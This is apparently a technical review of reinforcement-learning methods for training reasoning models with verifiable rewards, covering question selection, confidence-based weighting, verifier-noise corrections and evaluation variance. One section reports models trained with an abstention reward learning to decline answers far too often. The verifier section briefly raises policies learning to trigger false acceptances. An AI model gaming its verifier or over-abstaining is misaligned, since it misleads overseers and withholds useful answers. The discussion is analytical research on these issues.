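| HotpotQA, F1 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 60.8 |

The entropy version achieved about 70% of GCPO's gain on each test, although the paper's title says that semantic entropy fails. GCPO also beat the entropy version in mathematics, by five to six points on MATH-500, but that comparison has no plain GRPO run, so it doesn't show whether either factor helps with right-or-wrong rewards.

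### Aiming for a success rate of one half

With right-or-wrong rewards, the variance of the reward on a question is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. According to *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Foster and colleagues showed that choosing the questions with the most reward variance amounts to maximising the expected improvement.

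To see why in a simplified model, suppose a question's success rate p is a logistic function of a score z, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and an update raises z by a small fixed amount. The success rate then rises in proportion to the function's slope, p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 for a question with a 50% success rate and about 0.01 for one with a 1% success rate, so the same update raises the first question's success rate about 25 times as much.

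That calculation maximises pass@1. For pass@k, the slope is k · p · (1 − p)^k, which peaks at p = 1 / (k + 1). For pass@16, the slope peaks at 0.36 when the success rate is about 6%, and is only 0.0001 at 50%. Choosing questions with a success rate near 50% therefore suits a trainer who wants accurate single answers, but it neglects the harder questions where further training would raise pass@k most.

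*VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) drops questions with low reward variance. It divides the variance of each question's group of 16 rollouts by the largest possible value and requires a result of at least 0.3 in the first 20 steps and 0.8 after that. The first threshold keeps groups with 2 to 14 successes, and the second keeps groups with 5 to 11, so VCRL never trains on a group with only one success. Under the second threshold, a question with a true success rate of 10% passes less than 2% of the time.

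To keep batches full, VCRL replaces the dropped questions with stored ones that passed the threshold earlier. Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models for 500 steps with each method and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 41.8% with GRPO and 49.4% with VCRL for the four-billion-parameter model, and 50.3% and 57.8% for the eight-billion-parameter model. DAPO, whose dynamic sampling removes only uniform groups, scored slightly below GRPO. Although the number of steps was the same, VCRL needs extra rollouts if the model answers the stored questions again, as VCRL's objective implies.

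The gain did not appear in a larger comparison. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, logic and science, with 12 runs per method and matched random seeds. One method kept only questions with a success rate strictly between 20% and 80%, which means two or three successes in five rollouts. Its average accuracy on 12 tests was 0.08 points higher than that of ordinary GRPO, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.67 to 0.82. GRPO raised accuracy by 7.76 points, so the model had room to learn.

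VCRL refills the batch after filtering, while the filter in *DataFlex-RL* leaves the update smaller. VCRL's gain may therefore come from training on more useful groups per step rather than from excluding the others. The null result suggests that the excluded groups, including those with only one success, contributed little to single-answer accuracy over 300 steps. Liang and colleagues did not measure pass@k, where rare successes should matter more.

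A trainer can still save computation by skipping groups that contribute little. Zhao et al. (2025), in *UFO-RL*, report that training on 10% of the data, chosen by uncertainty, matched or beat training on all of it and was up to 16 times faster.

### Separating difficulty from lack of evidence

A measured success rate can be low because the question is hard or because the trainer has seen too few rollouts. *Efficient RLVR Training via Weighted Mutual Information Data Selection* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces INSIGHT, which distinguishes these cases by keeping a probability distribution over each question's success rate instead of a single estimate.

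The distribution starts uniform, so every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After S successes and F failures it becomes a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. Writing n for the sum of the two parameters and m for the mean,

m = (S + 1) / n

standard deviation = √(m(1 − m) / (n + 1))

Two questions with the same observed success rate of 12.5% can then look quite different:

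| Observed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 8 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 8 successes in 64 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The first question could plausibly have a success rate of 5% or 40%. The second is almost certainly hard.

One more rollout reduces the variance of the distribution by m(1 − m) / (n + 1)² on average. That is 0.0013 for the first question and 0.000026 for the second, a ratio of about 50. For a question with 32 successes in 64 rollouts, which a rule based only on difficulty would rank first, the reduction is just 0.000056. Rules that favor success rates near one half can therefore keep choosing questions whose success rates are already well estimated.

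INSIGHT's score uses mutual information, the expected fall in the entropy of the distribution, in place of the fall in variance. For a single rollout, this is 0.046 for the first question and 0.007 for the second, so the contrast is about six to one. The full score is

m(1 − m) · exp(−η(m − μ)²) · mutual information

where μ is a preferred success rate and η sets how strongly the score favours it. The best setting for μ was usually 0.3. Because training changes the policy, INSIGHT also lets old counts fade.

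Zhou and colleagues scored a large set of candidate questions at each step and generated rollouts only for the best-scoring ones. The table shows the average percent accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model on one arithmetic puzzle and five mathematics tests.

| Choice of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 |
| Least evidence | 63.9 |
| Mean success rate nearest one half | 64.6 |
| INSIGHT | 65.0 |
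| Dynamic sampling | 66.2 |

Choosing the least-tested questions did no better than choosing at random. Learning more about a question's success rate doesn't by itself make the policy better at answering it. Selecting questions by difficulty alone produced about two-thirds of INSIGHT's gain, and the remaining 0.3 points could be chance. Dynamic sampling did best, but it has to generate groups of answers that it then discards. INSIGHT's clearer benefit is speed, since on the arithmetic puzzle it reached accuracy comparable to random selection's in as little as about 45% of the steps.

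INSIGHT never excludes a hard question. After eight failures the mean is 0.10, so the question keeps a nonzero score and can return to training when the policy improves or the old counts fade. Filters based on past results can be stricter. GRESO, described in *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), uses each question's record to skip those likely to give zero advantages. If the policy has a 5% success rate on a question, it would still fail all 24 rollouts over three visits 29% of the time, and the record would wrongly suggest that it can't solve the question.

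### Combining confidence with difficulty

CoDaPO, the method in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, multiplies each question's advantages by

v = c · (1 − 4(d − ½)²)

where d is the share of wrong rollouts and c is the policy's confidence, a geometric mean of token probabilities across the group. The difficulty term equals 4p(1 − p), the same curve as GCPO's reward factor and VCRL's threshold. It largely cancels GRPO's boost for rare successes. A lone success among eight has an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO, and the difficulty term reduces it to 1.16, close to the 1 that each success gets in a balanced group.

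The confidence term favours questions that the policy answers confidently, whether rightly or wrongly, but it adds little. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 30.4% for GRPO, 31.3% with the difficulty term alone, 31.0% with the confidence term alone and 31.5% with both. In another of the paper's comparisons, what seems to be the same combination scored 32.0%, so differences of half a point may be noise. Favouring questions that the policy answered unconfidently scored 31.2% in that comparison.

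CoDaPO also gives some questions more rollouts. It ranks the 16 questions in a batch by v, takes the top four and answers each four more times in fresh groups of eight. This raised the average on the three tests to 32.8%. With the same total number of training steps, the full method scored 41.3% on seven mathematics tests and GRPO scored 39.1%.

According to the paper, the repetition helps the policy find its first correct answers to hard questions. If the policy's success rate on a question is 2%, it has a 15% chance of at least one correct answer in eight rollouts and a 48% chance in 32. But if the first eight all fail, d is 1 and v is 0, so the question can reach the top four only when fewer than four questions in the batch have mixed results. The extra rollouts go mainly to questions with success rates near one half, where the policy has already found correct answers.

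### Giving hard questions more rollouts

A trainer who wants more first successes has to move rollouts from easier questions to harder ones. Suppose there are 64 rollouts for four questions, two with a success rate of 50% and two with 5%. With 16 rollouts per question, each hard question has a 56% chance of producing at least one success. Moving eight rollouts from each easier question to a hard one raises that chance to 71%. Each easier question, with its remaining eight rollouts, still has a 99% chance of producing at least one success and one failure.

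This reallocation produces more successes on hard questions and also gives each one a larger advantage. A lone success gets 3.87 in a group of 16 and 4.80 in a group of 24. If the successes are guesses, both effects reinforce guessing. A trainer could avoid the second effect by making the size of the advantage independent of group size.

### Stopping or discarding rollouts

Some methods use less compute on a question by pruning its rollouts. PODS generates a full group and then trains on the subset with the most varied rewards. Liang and colleagues tested a version that kept half of each group, and accuracy changed by −0.58 points (interval −1.39 to 0.23).

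Pruning during generation reduces the compute needed for both sampling and updates, because the trainer stops rollouts that look unpromising before they finish. The verifier cannot yet check their answers, so if the trainer relies on the model's confidence, it will tend to stop rare valid solutions along with errors.

Pruning wrong rollouts also makes a question look easier than it is. Suppose a group of eight rollouts would have two correct and six wrong, and the trainer stops three of the wrong ones early. GRPO then calculates a success rate of 40% instead of 25%. The advantage of each correct rollout falls from 1.73 to 1.22, and that of each remaining wrong rollout falls from −0.58 to −0.82. The trainer can correct this by counting the stopped rollouts as failures when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation, although that assumes they would have failed.

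### Learning from uniform groups

Subtracting a fixed value from each reward, instead of the group's mean, restores a training signal in groups with identical rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a baseline of 0.5, every rollout gets an advantage of −0.5 in an all-wrong group and +0.5 in an all-correct group.

Penalising every wrong answer can still teach the policy something, because on average it pushes the policy in the same direction as rewarding correct ones. This may be why training on all-wrong groups improved pass@256 in the overtraining experiments. If the policy can never solve the question, the penalties cancel on average, leaving only noise. A solution then has to come from elsewhere, such as the teacher guidance that *Unlocking the Unsolvable* uses instead of filtering these questions out.

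When every rollout for a question is correct, rewarding them all equally risks overtraining, as it does on other solved questions. Giving more weight to the less confident rollouts would counteract this, but confidence alone would then determine which answers gain probability, because the verifier gives every rollout the same reward.

### What happens to a lone success

Evidence conflicts on how useful hard questions are. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* cites an experiment by Pikus and colleagues in which training on the hardest problems gave disproportionate gains over uniform sampling. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, however, training only on the hardest level of MATH gave 38.0% on the seven tests, compared with 39.1% for the full set. The hardest level is also much smaller, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the lower score.

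The methods treat hard questions very differently. The table compares the advantage of a single success among 16 rollouts with that of each success in a balanced group. It leaves out the effect of disagreement between answers, which is small in SEED-GRPO and at most about 20% in GCPO. For CoDaPO, it uses a confidence of 0.9.

| Method | 1 of 16 correct | 8 of 16 correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
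| GRPO | 3.87 | 1.00 | 3.9 |
| INSIGHT | 3.87 | 1.00 | 3.9 |
| GCPO | 4.07 | 1.22 | 3.3 |
| SEED-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| CoDaPO | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| VCRL | dropped | 1.00 | 0 |

INSIGHT keeps GRPO's advantages and changes only how often each question appears. In SEED-GRPO, most of the reduction comes from omitting the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, and not from the uncertainty score.

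CoDaPO and VCRL offer the most protection against lucky answers, but they suppress rare valid solutions just as much, because a success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose two questions each have a success rate of 1/16, and the policy guesses blindly whenever its reasoning fails. If the answer is an integer from −10 to 10, only about 25% of the correct answers come from reasoning. If it is an integer from −100 to 100, about 93% do. Every method in the table would still give the two questions the same weight for the same set of results.

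## How can weighting bias what the model learns?

A weight shared by all of a question's rollouts changes how much that question counts in training. A weight that differs between rollouts has the same effect as changing the reward, so it can favour one correct answer over another. Weights based on confidence also shift as the policy changes, which can strengthen or weaken their effect over time.

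### One weight per question

With q as the success rate, ∇q as the direction that raises it fastest and the group's mean reward as the baseline, the average update from a group of G rollouts with C correct is

C(G − C) / G · ∇q / (q(1 − q))

Multiplying every advantage in the group by the same positive factor changes the size of this update but not its direction. The factor can depend on C, as it does when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A shared weight can still bias training across questions, because the model uses the same parameters to answer all of them and an improvement on one can reduce accuracy on another. If the weight is zero, the model also learns nothing from that question.

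### Three answers with different weights

Consider a policy with three possible answers to a question: A, which is correct and has a probability of 0.6; B, which is correct and has 0.1; and C, which is wrong and has 0.3. Let f be an answer's weight times its advantage. Sampling answer k raises its raw score by f_k(1 − p_k), and sampling another answer j lowers the score of k by f_j · p_k. With a step size of 1, the average change in the score of k is therefore

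p_k (f_k − f̄)

where f̄ is the average of f over the policy's answers. This expression has the form of the replicator equation, a model of natural selection in which f is fitness. Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), derive a similar process for GRPO, in which recurring ways of reasoning compete instead of single answers.

The success rate is 0.7, so the advantages are 0.3 for A and B and −0.7 for C. The table shows the average changes in raw score under four rules and the resulting first-order change in B's probability.

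| Rule | A | B | C | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.180 | 0.030 | −0.210 | −0.002 |
| Favour uncertain successes and confident errors | 0.050 | 0.023 | −0.074 | +0.001 |
| Favour confident successes and uncertain errors | 0.130 | 0.007 | −0.136 | −0.003 |
| Keep only A | 0.072 | −0.018 | −0.054 | −0.004 |

The second rule uses weights of 1 − p for correct answers and p for wrong ones, and the third rule swaps them. Under the second rule, B gets 32% of the total increase, up from 14% without weights, but the total is about a third as large. The score gap between A and B still widens, but more slowly.

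Without weights, B's score rises but its probability falls slightly, because A's score rises much more. When the trainer keeps only A's rollouts, both B's score and its probability fall, even though B is correct and no rollout penalised it. Dropping B's rollouts but keeping the penalty on C would change B's score by only +0.003.

Weighting also makes the average update depend on the baseline, the constant subtracted from the rewards. Without weights, any constant gives the same average update. With the second rule's weights of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, raw rewards of 1 and 0 change the scores by 0.042, 0.057 and −0.099, so B gains more than A. Subtracting the mean reward before applying the same weights makes B gain less than half as much as A.

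A single factor per group can have a similar effect if it depends on confidence, as CoDaPO's does. For example, if each group has two answers and the factor is the geometric mean of their probabilities, a group containing A and C has a factor of 0.42 and a group containing B and C has a factor of 0.17. A success with A therefore gets nearly two and a half times the weight of a success with B.

### The reward that the weights imply

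In a simple case, the altered reward has an exact form. With rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline, and the weights of the second rule, the average update increases

success rate − ½ · Σ p²

The sum Σ p² is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B scores 0.75, while one that always answers A scores 0.5. This bias is mild, because the highest-scoring policy still never gives a wrong answer. The third rule instead increases ½ · Σ p² minus the failure rate. This quantity is highest when the policy always gives the same correct answer.

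GRPO's advantages shrink to zero as the success rate approaches 1, so training can stop long before the correct answers are equally likely. Ke and colleagues adopt a related goal for SCARL, that responses with the same outcome should have the same confidence.

For whole rollouts, p is the probability of the exact text, not of the method it uses. Suppose method A can be worded in 100 equally likely ways, each with a probability of 0.006, while method B always has the same wording. The second rule then gives each wording of A a weight of 0.994 and B a weight of 0.9, so it slightly favours the method that already dominates. UCAS and SCARL compare rollouts within a group, which makes the weights differ more, but neither distinguishes a rare method from a rare wording.

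### Upward and downward pushes

A group of rollouts also affects answers that it doesn't contain. The raw score of an absent answer k changes by −p_k times the sum of f over the group. Under GRPO this sum is zero, so the score doesn't change. If the sum is negative, the update lowers the scores of the sampled answers on balance and raises those of the absent ones. A positive sum reinforces whatever the policy happened to sample.

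UCAS does not keep the sum at zero, because Xie and colleagues don't rescale the advantages after applying their weights. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, multiplying the advantages by the UCAS weights gives these totals:

- upward: 1.73 × (0.71 + 1.12) = 3.17
- downward: 0.58 × (1.41 + 5 × 0.89) = 3.39

Under GRPO, both totals are 3.46. The imbalance of −0.22 from weighting is small, but it grows when the policy is more confident in its correct rollouts than in its incorrect ones. If the two correct rollouts were the confident ones, the totals would be 2.45 upward and 3.09 downward. Doubling α to 0.4 would change them to 1.73 and 2.75. The token penalty in UCAS adds at most 0.08 to the downward total in a group of eight.

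UCAS outperformed its baseline despite a small imbalance, so imbalance on that scale seems tolerable. Larger imbalances are riskier. SCARL lost 9.4 points without its class normalisation, and GRPODropout collapsed when the remaining advantages were not rebalanced.

### Repairing the balance

Trainers can divide the weights by their average within each class, subtract the group's average after weighting (recentring), or limit the weights to a fixed range. The table shows each repair applied to the second rule.

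| Repair | A | B | C | B's share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.023 | −0.074 | 32% |
| Normalise within classes | 0.153 | 0.057 | −0.210 | 27% |
| Recentre | 0.050 | 0.023 | −0.074 | 32% |
| Limit weights to 0.5–1.5 | 0.083 | 0.026 | −0.109 | 24% |

Normalising within classes, as SCARL does, works best here. Compared with using no weights, C falls by the same amount and B gains almost twice as much. Normalising this way keeps the preference for B over A, so it doesn't help if B is a lucky guess.

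Recentring leaves the average update unchanged because the formula already subtracts f̄, but it removes the imbalance from each group. In the UCAS example, both totals become 3.22. But it can make a correct rollout's advantage negative if the rollout's weight is small enough. With only A kept, f̄ is 0.18, so B's value falls from 0 to −0.18.

Limiting the weights reduces the bias without removing it, and prevents one rollout from dominating the group. With 16 rollouts and α = 0.2, UCAS naturally limits each weight to between 0.46 and 2.17.

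Trainers also need to detach the weights, treating them as constants when computing the gradient. Otherwise, training also changes the policy in order to alter the weights. For a correct answer with weight 1 − p, differentiating the weight changes the multiplier from A(1 − p) to A(1 − 2p), where A is the advantage. At p = 0.6 and A = 0.3, the multiplier becomes −0.06, so each rollout of a correct answer would lower that answer's probability. SCARL avoids this by computing its weights from the policy that generated the rollouts and holding them fixed through all updates on the batch.

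### Scores that change with the policy

Detached weights still change between batches. Under the second rule, a correct answer loses weight as it becomes more likely, so the preference weakens as it takes effect. Under the third rule, a likely answer gains weight and becomes even more likely, while B loses weight as its probability falls.

A score can also drift if it sums log-probabilities over tokens, because longer rollouts then look more uncertain. If the "confident" and "uncertain" successes in the example group both averaged −0.1 per token, they would differ only in length, at 200 and 600 tokens. The UCAS formula, if applied to summed log-probabilities, would give the long success 59% more weight than the short one, and SCARL gives it about 8% more. Over many updates, such weights could make answers longer, which would change the scores again.

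Averaging log-probability over tokens creates a different shortcut. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) point out in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that predictable filler raises the average without improving the solution. For example, adding 200 filler tokens at −0.01 each to a 200-token rollout with an average of −0.30 raises the average to −0.155. A rule that favours confident successes would then reward padding. Huang and colleagues instead measure how much a solution's log-probability has grown relative to a frozen reference model, so filler that was already predictable adds little.

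### When claiming uncertainty earns a reward

The feedback is stronger when the policy can earn a reward by stating that it is uncertain. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a model that declined to give a definite answer received a fixed reward, set between 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one.

Suppose six of eight rollouts are wrong and the other two express uncertainty. GRPO gives each uncertain rollout an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer gets when two of eight are correct. The size of the reward for uncertainty doesn't matter here, because GRPO standardises rewards within the group. On an easy question, with six rollouts right, one wrong and one uncertain, a reward of 0.5 for uncertainty gives the uncertain rollout an advantage of −0.90. So the policy learns to express uncertainty on hard questions and to stop expressing it on easy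 ones.

On mathematics, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned to express uncertainty every time when the reward for doing so was 0.5 or more, while a stronger Qwen model almost never did. The Llama model's F1 score, which also penalises declining to answer, was 20.1 under ordinary GRPO, 9.0 with a reward of 0.5 and 4.3 with a reward of 0.8.

UCPO, their alternative, standardises right and wrong answers separately from uncertain ones. An uncertain rollout then gets a share γ of the advantage of a correct rollout:

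γ = P_w / (P_u + P_w) · (1 − P_u) − P_r / (P_r + P_w) · P_u

where P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain rollouts. If six of eight rollouts are uncertain, one is right and one is wrong, γ is −0.34 and the uncertain rollouts get a negative advantage. A fixed reward of 0.8 would give them +0.27 and reinforce the habit further. UCPO also drops groups that lack either a right or a wrong answer, which removes the case with the advantage of 1.73.

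The Llama model's precision on the mathematics questions it answered was 28.5% with UCPO, up from 20.1% with GRPO, and its F1 rose to 22.7. On general multiple-choice questions, precision rose from 49.3% to 58.6%, but F1 fell from 49.3 to 43.1, so by that measure the model still declined to answer too often.

UCAS and SCARL are less exposed to this problem because their weights multiply the advantage, so an uncertain error gets a smaller penalty but never a reward. Methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, such as ISPO, don't have this protection.

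### Updates that raise entropy

Favouring uncertain successes and confident errors slows entropy collapse, but entropy can also rise too far. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, found that a sharp rise in entropy accompanied the collapse of the reward in their runs. For an update on one sampled token s, the covariance formula for the change in entropy H becomes the prediction that they use:

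ΔH ≈ −ηρA [p_s log p_s − Σ p_j² log p_j + H(p_s − Σ p_j²)]

Here η is the step size and ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and with η, ρ and A all equal to 1, rewarding the likely token lowers entropy by 0.04 and rewarding the unlikely one raises it by 0.36.

YSS and colleagues tested four combinations of model and dataset, using two four-billion-parameter models. For each, they chose a DAPO configuration that collapsed, and made four updates per batch. They then dropped updates whose predicted change, leaving out η, was above 0.1 or 0.2. Training stayed stable in all four cases. When they also dropped updates with a predicted change below −0.1, training collapsed earlier than with no filter. A Gemma model trained on MATH-500 collapsed at about step 250 instead of 500.

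The second filter removed more updates than the first but made training less stable, so the benefit of the first didn't come simply from making fewer updates. This is good evidence that the direction of the entropy change matters, at least in configurations prone to collapse. The main comparisons measure reward and entropy, so they don't show whether the models in the stable runs still produced rare valid solutions.

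The stabilising filter removes some of the updates that UCAS and SCARL strengthen. If the advantage is 1, the filter would drop the update on the unlikely token in the example, even though that token may have led to an unusual correct solution. Boosting surprising successes therefore makes more sense when entropy is falling than when it is rising.

### Narrowing without weights

Chance can narrow a policy even when training treats every correct answer equally. Suppose a policy uses each of two correct methods with probability 0.35 and answers wrongly with probability 0.30. A group of eight rollouts might contain four uses of the first method, two of the second and two wrong answers. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.58, so the advantages sum to 2.31 for the first method and 1.15 for the second. The first method is then more likely to appear in later groups, where the average update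 favours it further, and nothing in GRPO restores the original balance.

A rare solution method can be absent from many updates. If the model uses a method with probability 0.1, 43% of groups of eight answers will not contain it. When other correct answers in those groups gain score, the method's score stays the same, so its probability tends to fall.

Huang and colleagues analyse this narrowing in terms of strategies. Two rollouts share a strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both respond similarly to updates from other rollouts. Their first theorem is that GRPO, DAPO and GSPO will, with high probability, concentrate nearly all of a question's probability on one strategy in fewer steps than a rollout has tokens. They assume that accuracy stays above 0 and below 1, and that the learning rate, clipping range and rollout length satisfy certain size conditions.

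According to a second theorem, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to be accurate across varied questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that narrowing eventually causes accuracy to collapse abruptly, as it did in several of their runs. But collapse may not be the usual outcome. In the overtraining experiments described earlier, pass@256 fell gradually while accuracy on MATH-500 held steady, and Huang and colleagues also expect some runs to avoid collapse.

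They also prove that a KL penalty can't always prevent narrowing. With fixed rewards, the best policy gives each strategy a share proportional to

reference share · exp(R / β)

where R is the strategy's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two strategies with equal rewards keep their reference proportions. But the second weighting rule gives A a value of 0.12 and B a value of 0.27. If these values stayed fixed, β was 0.03 and both strategies started with equal shares, B would end with 99.3%. In practice, B's weight falls as B becomes likelier, which limits the effect. A rule that favours confident successes has no such limit.

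Their remedy, Mesh Learning, directly preserves a variety of solution methods. Another model writes four short strategy descriptions for each question, and the policy attempts the question with each one. A penalty then discourages strategies whose correct solutions have gained the most log-probability since training began, and favors those whose correct solutions have gained the least. This avoids mistaking rare wording for a rare method, provided that the four descriptions give different methods.

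A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 56.7% on AIME 2026 with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with GRPO. Adding the strategy descriptions to GRPO without the penalty left the score at 43.3%, so the descriptions alone don't explain the gain. The gain is only about four problems out of 30, but Mesh Learning also led on the other three benchmarks for this model.

### Corrections for verifier errors

Trainers can also use weights to correct for an unreliable verifier. Let a be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. If the errors are random and the trainer subtracts the mean reward, the average update is the error-free update multiplied by

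J = 1 − a − b

Random errors therefore slow learning without changing its direction, as long as J is positive. At J = 0 the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns the wrong answers. Noise may still lower the final accuracy. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that noise makes training with a KL penalty settle at a lower success rate, because it weakens the reward but not the penalty. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the accuracy gap persisted even with many more rollouts per question.

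El Mansouri and colleagues replace the observed reward r with

(r − a) / J

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Averaged over the verifier's errors, the reward is exactly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Standard GRPO cancels this correction because it standardises the rewards. In Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.43 in this example. This strengthens the reward signal relative to the KL penalty but doesn't change the relative weight of accepted and rejected answers.

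For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate the variance the rewards would have without errors, and divide by its square root. With the same error rates, this raises the advantage of a single accepted answer among eight from 2.65 to 4.85. But if the policy's true success rate is 5%, only about 30% of accepted answers are correct. The correction is right on average, but it also increases the weight of individual false acceptances.

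The method was tested on GSM8K using two reward models as verifiers, with their error rates estimated from examples with known answers. Under Dr. GRPO, a one-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 52.5% to 59.2% with one of these verifiers. The table shows a small Qwen3 model's accuracy under GRPO.

| Verifier | No correction | Reward correction only | Reward and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
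| Llama-based | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

The first two columns should be equivalent, because standardising cancels the reward correction. But they differ by 3.7 points with the first verifier, so much of the gain from the full correction could be chance. In a test with artificial errors, the corrected Llama model scored 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for a run without errors. Removing noise can't explain why it scored higher than the error-free run, but a stronger reward signal relative to the KL penalty could.

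In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections for a verifier that accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b. The backward correction recovers an unbiased estimate of the error-free gradient and needs both rates. The forward correction recovers only the gradient's direction and needs only b. It gives accepted answers a value of b and rejected ones b − 1. At b = 0.2, these values are 0.2 and −0.8, so correct answers average 0 and wrong ones average −J, where J = 1 − a − b. The value of a therefore changes the size of the average update but not its direction.

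Cai and colleagues estimate b during training by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. They found that the forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward with real verifiers. Both corrections come after GRPO's standardisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

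These guarantees depend on errors being unrelated to the content of the answer. Suppose the verifier always accepts A, rejects B half the time because of its format, and makes no other errors. The average score changes are then 0.210 for A, −0.015 for B and −0.195 for C. B loses score although it is correct, as it would under a badly chosen weight. A correction based on the average error rate can't restore it, because it applies the same rate to A and B. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when wrong reference answers matched the model's own errors, even when it used the true error rates. Neither correction has been tested against false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger.

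## How can one tell whether a weighting rule helped?

A weighting rule can do well in one paper and badly in another. Xie and colleagues found that UCAS raised average accuracy by about six points over DAPO. When Ke and colleagues ran UCAS for comparison with SCARL, it scored 59.9%, well below plain GRPO's 66.0%. Few studies have run the controls needed to show that an uncertainty score itself makes a difference.

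### The two results for UCAS

The two experiments had little in common:

| | Xie and colleagues | Ke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters |
| Training questions | Harder MATH problems | About 17,000 competition problems |
| Rollouts per question | 16 | 8 |
| Measure | Accuracy with one answer | Pass@32 |
| DAPO, average | 41.2 and 50.5 | 55.8 and 67.1 |
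| UCAS, average | 47.3 and 56.7 | 48.1 and 59.9 |

UCAS builds on DAPO, so DAPO is the fairer baseline. In the second experiment, UCAS scored 7.7 and 7.2 points below DAPO. Both teams used batches of 512 questions and the same learning rate, so those settings don't explain why their results conflict.

The change of measure alone can't explain the discrepancy, because UCAS also beat DAPO on pass@32 in its own paper, by 92.2% to 88.1% on AMC. Poor settings for UCAS could explain it, but this is less likely because Ke and colleagues tried both the paper's recommended settings and the defaults in the published code, and reported the better result. SCARL was still tuned more, since they compared five values of its temperature on the test benchmarks.

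Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Over four training runs of the larger model, UCAS averaged 40.6% on AIME 2024 and DAPO averaged 28.1%, a gap of nearly five standard errors. In the other experiment, more than 80% of the four-billion-parameter model's deficit against GRPO came from two AIME tests with 60 problems in total. But the smaller model showed the same pattern, and training improved its score by only 1.5 points.

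That leaves the model, the training questions and the number of rollouts, which all changed together. Fewer rollouts make UCAS's standardised confidence scores noisier. The model could matter because the imbalance between UCAS's upward and downward pushes depends on how confident the model is in its correct answers. Both explanations are untested, but a researcher could test them by changing one element of the original setup at a time.

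### Thirty questions

If a model answers 30 questions once each with an average accuracy of 50%, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or about nine percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 32% to 68%.

Sampling more answers per question reduces only part of this error. With n questions and k answers to each,

variance of the score = (average of p(1 − p) / k + variance of p) / n

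where p is the model's success rate on a question. Suppose it solves ten questions 90% of the time, ten 50% of the time and ten 10% of the time. Going from one answer to 32 reduces the error from random answers from 6.9 points to 1.2. The error from the choice of questions stays at 6.0 points, so the total falls only from 9.1 to 6.1. When two methods answer the same questions, some of the remaining error cancels, because a hard question lowers both scores. Differences between training runs remain, however many answers the models give.

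Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing only the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) used 50 runs on AIME 2025 and warns that even two sets of five runs can give different results.

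Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated models trained with reinforcement learning under the same procedure. They found that several models trained from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not improve on that model's scores by more than their normal variation. Training the Qwen2.5-Math base models produced larger gains.

Small tests also make inconsistent procedures easy to spot. With one answer to each of 30 problems, a score must be a multiple of 3.3%. UCAS's 43.3% on AIME 2024 corresponds to 13 problems, but the 30.5% that Xie and colleagues report for DAPO doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems, so the two scores may come from different procedures. Without AIME, UCAS's lead on the larger model falls from 6.2 to 4.5 points.

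### Training runs and checkpoints

A narrow confidence interval can leave out the variation between training runs. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for giving the same answer to different presentations of a question. In one training run, the reward raised consistency by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 that covered only evaluation noise. With another random seed, the gain was 0.2 points. Changing the seed alone moved consistency by 1.3 to 2.8 points. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), an apparent gain for a web agent shrank to 0.6 points across six training runs.

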